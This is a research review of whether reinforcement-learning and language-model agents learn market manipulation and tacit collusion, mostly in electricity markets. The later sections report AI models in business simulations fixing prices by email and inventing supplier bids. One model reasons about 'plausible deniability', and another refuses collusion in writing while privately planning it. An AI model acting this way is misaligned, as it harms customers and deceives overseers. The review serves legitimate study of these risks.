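*Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market* (Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, 2021) tested a learner whose best strategy sometimes involved a loss. The study simulated the markets for balancing capacity and balancing energy, with three companies that each owned three to five plants. At first, only companies that had sold balancing capacity could sell balancing energy.

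The learning company used two algorithms, one for each market, both rewarded with the company's combined profit. Poplavskaya and colleagues trained them in turns over three simulated years and tested them in the fourth. For each plant, the capacity algorithm could choose one of seven prices, from well below cost to twice the cost, and one of four quantities, which made 21,952 combinations for the three plants.

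When one company learned and the others offered at cost, the operator's annual bill rose from €12 million to €19 million for balancing capacity and from €5.9 million to €18.8 million for balancing energy. The learner offered capacity below cost 16 percent of the time to secure a place in the energy market, where it earned about five times as much from supplying extra power.

Poplavskaya and colleagues then opened the energy market to companies that had not sold capacity. The learner almost stopped offering capacity below cost, since it no longer had to sell capacity to enter that market. The average price of energy for raising output fell by 72 percent, but the learner raised its capacity offers to recover some of the lost profit.

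Offering below cost to win business is usually legal, and no one here deceived the operator. But the strategy has the same structure as the schemes in which a trader loses money on one position to gain on another. The strategy appeared when the two markets were linked and nearly vanished without the link. It also depended on the shared reward, because a capacity algorithm that received only its own profits would have learned to avoid the losses.

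In another version, all three companies learned, and the capacity bill rose to between €54 million and €233 million. Much of that is an artifact of a backup seller that the researchers had added to prevent shortages. It had a fixed offer of €300 per MW and often had to fill the gap when the companies offered less capacity.

### What the designers built in

A result counts as stronger evidence of rediscovery if the agent could easily have done something else. By that standard, the experiments differ widely.

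| Experiment | What the agent chose | What the designers had settled | Could it have found a different kind of scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western US grid, 2010 | Markups on energy and reserves | A 16 percent ceiling on the energy markup | No |
| UK market, 2020 | Offer prices | A reward based on price, with companies already merged | No |
| Day-ahead and redispatch, 2023 | Price and quantity in both markets | The order of decisions | Yes, including plain withholding |
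| Six-bus grid, two markets, 2025 | The options in an earlier model | Which options to allow | Hardly |
| Six-bus grid, four markets, 2025 | Prices in all four markets and quantities in three | Which markets to practice in first | Yes |
| Local redispatch, 2026 | Quantity | Prices that already followed the scheme | No |
| Reactive power | Consumption of nine loads | The generators' offers and an overloaded grid | No |
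| Balancing, 2021 | Seven prices and four quantities per plant | The range of prices and a shared reward | Yes |

Giving an agent few choices determines which scheme it can find, but doesn't force it to use that scheme. Yu's generators could have kept their markups at zero. In Wolgast and Nieße's simulation, 10 to 40 equal-sized sellers had to offer all their capacity but could ask up to €600 per MWh for power that cost €60. Because they were competing, they learned to offer only slightly above cost. Yu's experiment is therefore good evidence that withholding was profitable and easy to learn, but no evidence that the generators could have invented a scheme.

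Designers also influence results when they correct a learner that has failed. Zobernig and colleagues knew what the best strategy looked like, so they could see in 2023 that their agents had missed it, and they changed the algorithm until it worked. A firm that had never heard of inc-dec gaming might have accepted the lower profit. But firms have good reason to try many training methods and keep whichever earns the most, which requires no knowledge of the scheme. The 2025 study used an automatic search to tune some of its training settings.

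Simulators also introduce errors. Wolgast and Nieße replaced the market calculation with a neural network to save time, and they warn that agents can learn to exploit the network's mistakes. A scheme found this way would earn nothing in a real market.

The most convincing results come from experiments that changed the agent's incentive and left it free to respond. The monopolist stopped inc-dec gaming under cost-based redispatch, and the balancing company dropped most of its below-cost offers when the energy market opened to everyone. Neither study shows that an agent with access to many markets would find the right pair without guidance. The four-market experiment comes closest to testing this, and its agent did poorly without the curriculum.

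### Schemes these experiments leave out

*How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?* (Zhu, Bu and colleagues, 2023) simulates traders who place virtual bids. They own no power plants and learn what prices to bid in the day-ahead market. Their reward is the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices, multiplied by the quantity traded. The model includes transmission rights, but their terms are fixed for a year and their value isn't part of the traders' reward. The traders therefore have no reason to lose money on virtual bids to make those rights more valuable, so the simulation can't show whether a learner would discover that scheme. Zhu and colleagues list one earlier study of manipulation across linked products, which solved an optimization problem instead of training a learner.

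None of the markets described in this section refunds fees according to trading volume or lets an agent hold a contract tied to a price index, so strategies that depend on either feature could not be tested in them. Inflated baselines have been partly tested. In the local markets that van der Holst and colleagues discuss, a seller declares its planned consumption or output and the operator pays for deviations from that plan, so a false plan can earn money in much the same way as a false baseline. But the seller can profit within a day, whereas the factory in the earlier example had to accept 40 hours of losses first.

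These markets also lack make-whole payments, even though JPMorgan's scheme needed only ordinary offers and daily feedback. To test the scheme, the six-bus model would need the payment, a plant with a minimum output, and a market that schedules that minimum as a block. Its agent, which could set only one price for each period, would also need to be able to price the minimum output separately from the rest, as JPMorgan did.

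## Simulations: learning agents and one another

Most of the agents described so far learned against rivals whose offers were fixed. Tacit collusion requires at least two sellers to learn to compete less aggressively. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear evidence that simple learning programs can do this on their own. The paper did not model an electricity market, but researchers who study power markets have borrowed its methods, and the same objections apply to their work.

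### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Two sellers offer similar products that cost them 1 per unit. Buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper product, and some buy neither. If each seller cared only about the current round, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 on each. The sellers choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

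Both sellers use Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Each bases its price on the two prices from the previous round. There are 225 possible pairs of prices and 15 prices to choose from in response, so each seller has 3,375 estimates to learn. The sellers start by choosing prices at random and explore less over time. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With typical settings, this took about 850,000 rounds.

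They measured the result by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 percent means full competition and 100 percent means a perfect cartel. The gain was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the main experiment, it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

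Calvano and colleagues tested whether the sellers had failed to learn that undercutting pays. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let it return to its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, however large the first cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases, typically losing 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

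The high prices also depended on foresight and memory. When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. A gain of about 12 percent could have come just from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price. Sellers without memory gained little more than that. In this market, at least, tacit collusion largely disappeared when theory predicted it would.

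### Training time and better rivals

The most detailed criticism comes from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. They point out that with γ at 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for at least 99.9 percent of the profit a seller is trying to maximize. During those rounds the sellers still choose prices almost at random, and collusion comes far too late to add much to that profit. They earn more than the competitive profit early on only because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random pricing would earn 22 percent less than competing.

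In a power market that clears every five minutes, 165 rounds last less than 14 hours. A generator cares about profits beyond that, so a realistic γ would be much closer to 1. But Q-learning works poorly when γ is that high. When den Boer and colleagues simplified the game to two prices, the share of sessions that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as γ approached 1. Training is also slow, since 850,000 five-minute rounds would take about eight years.

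Calvano and colleagues anticipated some of this, noting that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, that faster algorithms exist, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. To test how much of that training would carry over, they paired trained sellers with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

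Den Boer and colleagues answer that a firm can't learn its customers' demand in a simulator. This is less of an obstacle in electricity markets, where the pricing rules are public and demand barely reacts to price. A generator building a simulator would still have to guess how its rivals bid.

It is also unclear why a firm would choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a well-known algorithm that favors actions that have worked well before. The table gives a seller's profit gain, this time over the whole period that matters to the seller, with γ at 0.9999.

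| Seller's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both sellers earn less if both use it. In choosing an algorithm, they therefore face a version of the dilemma that the two plants at $80 faced. Nisan and Zerah also prove that certain learners, including the standard form of Exp3, cannot collude with one another in this kind of market. If firms compare algorithms and switch to the more profitable one, collusion between Q-learners may not last.

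In the later journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers must start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. They argue that this much synchronization suggests an explicit cartel agreement. But rivals that buy software from the same vendor could have similar settings without agreeing to.

### A punishment that proves less than it seems

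Den Boer and colleagues also question the forced price cut as evidence. In one of their examples, sellers A and B can each charge a high or a low price. Both charge the low price only if A charged the low price and B the high price in the previous round.

If an experimenter forces seller A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. A loses money by cutting its price, so this looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But if seller B cuts its price instead, A never responds. B could undercut A forever and earn 9 percent more per round, which an experimenter who tested only A would miss. The high prices last only because B hasn't learned to do this.

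In the two-price game, only about 43 percent of sessions ended in a collusive equilibrium. In most of the others, at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy. In about half of the sessions in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, and the profit gain was the same 85 percent. Undercutting could not have raised a seller's profit over time in those sessions, so lower profit in later rounds must have offset any immediate gain. Failure to learn therefore can't explain the high prices in those sessions.

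### Batteries and too little exploration

Failure to learn may matter more for storage. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a small number of agents that buy and sell a storable good, and applied the simulation to battery operation. The agents knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, and were instructed only to maximize profit. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration, rather than especially clever strategy, could be the cause.

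In a simple example, two batteries hold energy that cost $20 per MWh, and each can sell 20 or 30 MWh in the evening. The evening price per MWh is $110 minus $1 for every MWh they sell in total.

| | Rival sells 20 MWh | Rival sells 30 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from selling 20 MWh | $1,000 | $800 |
| Profit from selling 30 MWh | $1,200 | $900 |

Selling 30 MWh is always better, so two batteries that had learned properly would both do so and earn $900 each. Suppose instead that they have settled on 20 MWh by chance, and that each last sold 30 MWh when its rival was doing the same. Each then estimates its profit at $1,000 from selling 20 MWh and $900 from selling 30 MWh. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profit, a battery would have to try 30 MWh four times before its estimate for that quantity rose above $1,000. If it has almost stopped exploring, it may never try that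 many times. Prices then stay high, even though neither battery's algorithm accounts for retaliation.

Calvano and colleagues raise the same doubt about an older study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Those learners restricted output even more when they had no memory or foresight, so fear of retaliation can't have been the reason. In Calvano and colleagues' own game, however, the profit gain was generally higher when the sellers explored more. If too little exploration had caused the gain, more exploration would have reduced it.

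Customers pay the same in either case, but the remedy differs. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator may be able to bring about good outcomes by requiring decentralized learning or intervening during learning. In the battery example, making each battery sell 30 MWh a few times would end the high prices. The same intervention would probably fail against Calvano and colleagues' sellers, which went back to high prices after every forced price cut.

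### Four generators on a seven-bus grid

These results don't show whether generators would learn to collude on a real grid, where line limits can also raise prices. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou published the most thorough attempt to separate the effects of collusion and line limits in August 2026. They name two earlier studies of whether agents learn to collude in power markets. Liang and colleagues (2020) used the DDPG algorithm and examined how the weight on future profit affects the outcome. Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan (2022) used a form of Q-learning with a neural network and called an outcome collusive if every seller earned more than it would at any Nash equilibrium.

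That definition is clear, but applying it requires calculating every equilibrium, which is possible only in a simple market. It also doesn't show what keeps profits high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a version of Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan's grid, which was designed to allow strong collusion, but replaced the profit comparison with three tests of the agents' behavior.

The grid has seven buses and four generators with capacities of 42, 35, 40 and 40 MW. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 market environments by combining three features:

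| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Lines | With limits; without limits |
| Total demand | 66 MW; 85 MW; 96 MW |
| Generators' costs per MWh | All €20; from €10 to €30; from €1 to €40 |

Demand and costs stay constant within each environment, so only the agents' learning can change prices. Each generator divides its capacity into 12 equal blocks, and its offers rise in a straight line from its true cost. The agent chooses only the slope of that line. With a cost of €20 and a slope of 100, for example, it asks about €24 for the first block and €116 for the last. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that this narrow choice makes collusion harder to find, so finding it anyway is stronger evidence.

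The agents learned through a multi-agent version of TD3, the algorithm that found inc-dec gaming on the six-bus grid. Training took 100,000 market clearings per environment. Each agent bids from its memory of past rounds, without seeing its rivals' offers. During training, however, the networks that score its bids can also use joint information about the market, which rival companies would not normally share. The objection about synchronized training therefore still partly applies.

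### Why line limits raise prices

Without line limits, prices were only modestly higher than if every generator had offered at cost. The four generators have 157 MW between them, and any three could meet even the highest demand, so none is pivotal. With line limits, markups were much higher. They generally rose with demand and were higher when the generators had similar costs.

As in the two-node market, a full transmission line limits competition from distant plants, and one of the plants behind the line may become pivotal and able to raise the price alone.

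An observer can't tell from the price alone whether sellers are colluding. A single pivotal plant could charge $80, and so could two identical plants that had learned not to undercut each other. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to know what would happen if one seller changed its offer.

### Three tests for collusion

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested only the environments that looked most suspicious, where prices were stable, not all agents bid the maximum, and at least one agent could gain in the short run by changing its offer. The optimality deficit described earlier is this gain as a share of current profit.

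Three environments qualified, all with line limits. The other 15 were not tested, so the results say nothing about how common collusion is.

The first test, punishment of deviation, resembles Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut. After training, an optimizer takes over one generator and repeatedly chooses the offer that earns the most in the current auction, given its rivals' latest offers. The other agents keep using the strategies they learned. The environment passes if these agents lower their offers, reduce the deviating generator's profit and later return to their old offers.

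For the second test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the agents again with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. If the high prices depend on the threat of retaliation, offers should fall.

The third test examines the short-run profit from deviating. Starting from the learned offers, each generator in turn switches to its most profitable offer, and the process repeats. The environment passes if the first generators to switch gain at first but end up earning less than they did before the switching began.

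| Demand and cost differences | Did rivals punish the deviation? | Without memory and foresight | Did deviating pay at first, then backfire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large differences | Yes, all three | Similar offers, no punishment | Yes |
| Low demand, medium differences | Yes, two of three | Similar offers, no punishment | Yes |
| Medium demand, large differences | No | Similar offers, still no punishment | No |

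Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the two low-demand environments are consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high prices in the third environment to market power created by the grid.

In the second environment, one generator hardly reacted to the deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the other two had enough competitive capacity to punish the deviating generator alone, so the third could leave the cost to them. Members of real cartels also have a reason to leave punishment to others, since a price war is expensive for everyone who takes part.

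The second test is less convincing than the table suggests. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected offers to fall without memory and foresight, but offers did not fall consistently. They counted the test as passed because the punishment disappeared. Yet an agent with almost no memory can hardly respond to a past deviation, so the punishment would probably have disappeared whether or not it had been keeping offers high. They acknowledge that market power from the grid partly explains the high offers in all three environments. In Calvano and colleagues' game, by contrast, most of the profit gain disappeared when agents lacked memory or foresight.

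The two batteries that explored too little would pass the third test. If one switches to 30 MWh, its profit rises from $1,000 to $1,200, but when the other follows, each earns $900. The test therefore can't distinguish sellers that avoid a better offer because a rival would retaliate from sellers that haven't found it.

That leaves the punishment as the main evidence. It is notable because the agents could react only to prices and their own results. But Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced only one generator in each environment to deviate, so, as in den Boer and colleagues' example, another generator might have been able to undercut without any response. They also don't report how often the same pattern would appear if they retrained the agents, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions.

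The experiment is therefore good evidence that bidding agents can learn to retaliate in a power market. It is weaker evidence that retaliation kept prices high, since offers were about as high without it. The shape of the offers may have contributed to the high prices. Each agent offers its first block near cost and asks more for the later ones. In the theory of uniform auctions, sellers who bid in much the same way can collude even if they place no weight on future profit.

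### AI speculators

Training time is a much smaller obstacle in financial markets. Calvano and colleagues note that trades there are so frequent that learning agents could interact millions of times within days or even hours.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) took a theoretical model of a financial market and replaced its informed speculators, who know something about an asset's value that other traders don't, with reinforcement learning agents. The agents sustained supra-competitive profits without agreement, communication or intent, and the market became less efficient. Dou and colleagues found two separate mechanisms that can produce these profits and worked out when each one arises.

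A newer result concerns manipulation, not just high profits. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), Dou and Goldstein show that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

In the simplest form of such a scheme, speculators buy an asset at $50 and push its price to $52. Trend followers buy because the price is rising and push it to $55, and the speculators sell to them before it falls back. This is manipulation in the sense used here because the speculators' first purchases create a false signal. The closest documented power-market scheme is trading to move a price index, where a trade also makes money through its effect on the price.

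Power markets resemble financial markets in some respects. The same traders interact repeatedly, everyone sees the price, and rivals' offers are usually hidden when traders bid. Power markets' financial products, such as virtual bids, transmission rights and index-linked contracts, are the most similar, because traders can take large positions without owning a power plant.

Electricity markets are physically very different from financial markets. Calvano and colleagues point out that market power is typically more limited in financial markets than in markets for goods. In electricity, a limit on a transmission line can make a single plant indispensable, so a generator may be able to raise the price alone, while a speculator would more often need others to hold back as well. Most traders also can't store electricity to sell later at a higher price, and households don't use more of it because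 the price rose yesterday.

The trend-following scheme would need some other group of buyers that react to rising prices. These could be batteries whose software forecasts prices by extrapolating recent ones. If a higher price this hour led them to expect a still higher one later, they might charge now and push the current price up further. A rival that understood how they forecast could then sell to them at the higher price. None of the power-market simulations described here includes bidders that could be exploited this way.

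## Experiments with language model agents

Unlike the learners in the simulations above, which started with no knowledge of any market, a language model has been trained on text about many. It may retain details of Enron's trades or of the regulators' orders that explain other schemes. It can also plan a series of trades before making any of them, so it doesn't need millions of trials to find connections between markets.

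### What recall makes easier

The predicted ranking of schemes depended on how hard each would be to find by trial and error. Make-whole bidding ranked low because several prices have to be right at once. But FERC's order on JPMorgan gives the prices that worked, and a model that has memorized the order could try them on its first day. It also wouldn't have to learn through losses that a virtual bid must be big enough to congest the line.

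Recalling a past scheme can also mislead a model, because operators have changed many of the rules since Enron's trades and the scheme may now lose money. A model that has learned how those trades worked has probably also learned that some of the traders pleaded guilty. Whether this restrains it depends on its training and instructions.

Prior knowledge helped the language model in the electricity auction that Lotfi and colleagues simulated. In the early rounds, it completed more trades than the trial-and-error learner, which had to explore first. But an auction among neighbors differs greatly from a wholesale market with redispatch and transmission rights. Most other experiments have had language models set prices as ordinary shops do, where the concern is collusion.

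### One model, two wordings

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. A separate copy of the model set each seller's prices. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The copies were not given the demand formula or told that their rival was a computer, and they could not send messages.

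Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instruction to "maximize the user's profit in the long run", running each 21 times. One added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. The second version gave the model no new information, since agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

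In a power market that clears every five minutes, 300 rounds take 25 hours. The Q-learners would have needed about eight years.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the models' notes, 221 expressed a wish to avoid a price war. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars and had it choose a price again. This raised the price by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 trials, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The written reasoning therefore influences the price, but these notes explain only a small part of the 0.46 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices in this market.

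Fish and colleagues also found that a seller tended to cut its price slightly after its rival did, which they interpret as punishment. With the first wording, a rival's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next round, and with the second wording, a cut of only 0.002.

The 2026 version of the paper reports that the high prices persist with the much more capable GPT-5.2. It also suggests that models may have learned to collude from published antitrust cases and research. If so, each new case adds to the material that future models learn from. Researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behavior to particular documents, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

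### Other models, other results

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran a version of this market with four sellers and models from four companies. Lee used each company's cheapest model, turned its reasoning down as far as possible, and told the models to "maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run". Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

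| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled | Notes containing "collude" or "collusion", in all markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.91 | 79% | 19 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.29 | 72% | 19 | 23% |
| DeepSeek Flash (DeepSeek) | 1.51 | 24% | 14 | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 2.62 | −15% | 0 | 0.1% |

GPT-5 nano's profit gain was negative because its prices usually drifted above the monopoly level and the sellers lost customers, not because the sellers competed. Electricity demand barely responds to price, so the same aimless drift could be profitable in a power market.

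Real competitors would probably buy their models from different vendors. Lee found an average profit gain of 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The particular mix seemed to matter more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent, while one seller of each kind reached only 2 percent.

Lee's sellers rarely punished rivals for undercutting their high prices. After round 30, Claude lowered its price in response to only 18 percent of new undercuts, and Gemini to 22 percent. When DeepSeek shared a market with Gemini, it charged 6 cents less and earned more. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because the models had stopped adjusting them, much like the two batteries that explored too little. A conventional optimizer in the same market could have undercut the models and kept the gains.

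*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for inferring punishment from price patterns and from the models' own text. It instead forces a price cut and compares the response with that of a rival that doesn't punish. It also trains language models with reinforcement learning. A model trained against a rival that cheats learned to punish price cuts in only 4 of 9 training runs. A model trained against a rival that copies its last price earned the same profits when paired with itself, without punishing.

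More sellers can make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which used a small DeepSeek model, two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion and four took 542. Five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. But Lee's four Claude sellers settled on a price within 15 rounds, so no fixed number of competitors makes a market safe.

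The software around the model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller takes every sale and most conventional algorithms end up pricing close to cost. Language models that saw the full price history and set one price per round, as in Fish and colleagues' design, could still keep prices high. In a second design, the model received a summary and chose a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds, and a simple program drew prices from that range. Prices then moved towards the competitive level. The second design needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm might adopt it to save money and end up competing harder.

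### Cartels by email

The models in the experiments above could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. In one version, several models compete and can email one another. According to the broadcaster Radio Royal, the instruction was "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" after a year.

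In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor to propose charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the business magazine Inc. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that the model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

The next models recognized the problem more explicitly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors. In one run, the model wrote, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" It concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In another case, it declined because colluding was "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing.

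Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial reversal twelve days later. Across five competitive runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

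In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Knowing that something is illegal evidently stopped only some kinds of misconduct. In another case, according to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

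Models can also break their agreements with each other. In the August 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. Claude Opus 5 won with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids and broke agreements with its rivals.

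A model could reasonably interpret the blunt instruction "whatever it takes" as permission for this conduct. Measuring how much of the conduct that wording caused would require a comparison with milder wording.

### Telling a model to behave

A real trading firm would add a compliance instruction. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested several such instructions in a market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93.

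| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| The same, with a warning that behavior will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| The same, with a warning that thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 44% |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |

Telling the models to avoid collusion left customers worse off, because it raised the average price almost to the monopoly level. It also cut the models' profit gain by more than half. Two sellers that always charged $1.90 would have earned nearly the full monopoly profit, so the models' prices must have differed from each other or fluctuated. The models may have stopped coordinating without starting to compete.

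Fines from a second AI agent acting as a warden lowered the price only slightly, to $1.64. Steering the model's reasoning directly, instead of giving it another instruction, lowered the price to $1.49.

*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models decided how much of two products to make and divided the market between them without communicating. The later paper compares a ban on collusion written into the prompt with a system that applies published rules while the agents trade and logs what happens. According to Lee, the enforcement system reduced collusion and the ban alone did not.

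Clear rules may be easier for models to follow. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents for trading without required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while the weaker MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The model that fixed prices in most of Andon Labs' simulations thus complied fully with a specific, enforced rule.

Many power-market schemes don't break a specific rule. A model told to obey the market's rules could have submitted most of JPMorgan's make-whole bids, because the rules allowed sellers to enter them. To refuse, the model would have had to judge that a permitted offer was deceptive.

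Firms will also adjust their prompts to earn more. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process rewrote the agents' prompts over three rounds to increase profit. Agents with the original prompt already charged high prices, and the rewritten prompts made their collusion more stable. A firm could get the same result through routine tuning, without anyone intending collusion.

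### From vending machines to power trading

Bidders in a power auction typically see the market price but not their rivals' current offers, whereas most models in these experiments saw every seller's price. Hiding rivals' prices may not be enough to keep prices at competitive levels. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, a model that could not see its rival's prices learned to stay just below them. The rival kept returning to a high price, and both could end up charging more than cost.

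Language models could also use schemes that ordinary bidding software can't. An agent with access to email and scheduling forms could report false consumption, as Enron did in its Fat Boy scheme, or recruit a partner for Ricochet. The vending models have already shown the necessary behavior by inventing rival quotes and proposing joint pricing to competitors.

It is unclear how the models' awareness of being tested affects these results. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. This made price-fixing easier for the model to excuse, since no real customer would pay more, but also led it to consider what punishment the simulation might include. The model could therefore behave better or worse in a live market, where customers and regulators are real.

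Results may also become outdated quickly. Andon Labs found less collusion in Opus 4.8 than in earlier Claude models, then more in Fable 5 within two weeks. Lee does not expect the ranking of the four models to last. High prices persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so some tendencies do survive large gains in ability, but a firm that tested its bidding agent could not assume that a newer model would behave the same way a few months later.

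There is less evidence on manipulation than on collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a reinforcement learning trader that controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed market sentiment, which raised its own profit by about 50 percent. The reinforcement learner devised this manipulation through false signals, and the language model only wrote the posts. The survey found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

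### An experiment on recall

None of these experiments gave a language model the chance to use a documented power-market scheme. The old 50 MWh plant from the inc-dec example would make a simple test, because the scheme makes money for its owner under market-based redispatch and loses money under cost-based redispatch.

The experimenter would give the model the rules, the plant's costs and an instruction to maximize profit, with no mention of inc-dec gaming. The prompt would describe an electricity market in half of the runs and, in the other half, a different setting with the same numbers and rules, such as a delivery company that sells space on a road of limited capacity.

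| Description | Market-based payment | Cost-based payment |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | Scheme gains $750 | Scheme loses $1,000 |
| Delivery company | Scheme gains $750 | Scheme loses $1,000 |

A model that works from the rules should use the scheme whenever it is profitable, regardless of the description, while one that relies on recall should use it more often in the electricity version and may try it there even when it loses money. The experimenter would also record whether the model used the scheme on the first day and whether its notes mentioned Enron. The experimenter would need about 40 runs per condition to distinguish a model that uses the scheme in 30 percent of runs from one that uses it in 60 percent. That is more than three times as many runs as Andon Labs did for each model.

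A capable model might recognize the electricity market behind the delivery story, so the experiment should include a second scheme that the researchers invent and never publish, as profitable and complex as inc-dec gaming. If models found both schemes about equally often, recall would matter little. If they found only the famous one, they would be less likely to discover new loopholes, and operators could concentrate on the known ones. Repeating the runs with an instruction to avoid manipulation would show whether a model can recognize an unfamiliar scheme as improper when it has no court case to recall.

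## Evidence from bidding software in use

The agents in the simulations and experiments so far traded in markets built by researchers, but commercial software also bids in real markets, most visibly for batteries. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so every few minutes its owner must decide whether a stored megawatt-hour is worth more now or later. Owners usually leave that decision to software called an autobidder, and in Australia the resulting bids are public.

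### How much software trades, and what kind

Australia offers the best view of who runs this software. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) matched 42 of 52 large batteries in the country's main power market to 11 software providers, using investor filings, owners' public statements and known bundles of hardware and software. Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of the batteries, with 2.32 GW of capacity, and Fluence's Mosaic runs 10, with 2.19 GW. Together they control about two thirds of the matched capacity. Fluence has 63 percent in New South Wales, and Tesla has 59 percent in Queensland and 57 percent in Victoria. South Australia is more fragmented, and the largest share there, 29 percent, belongs to the in-house system of the energy company AGL.

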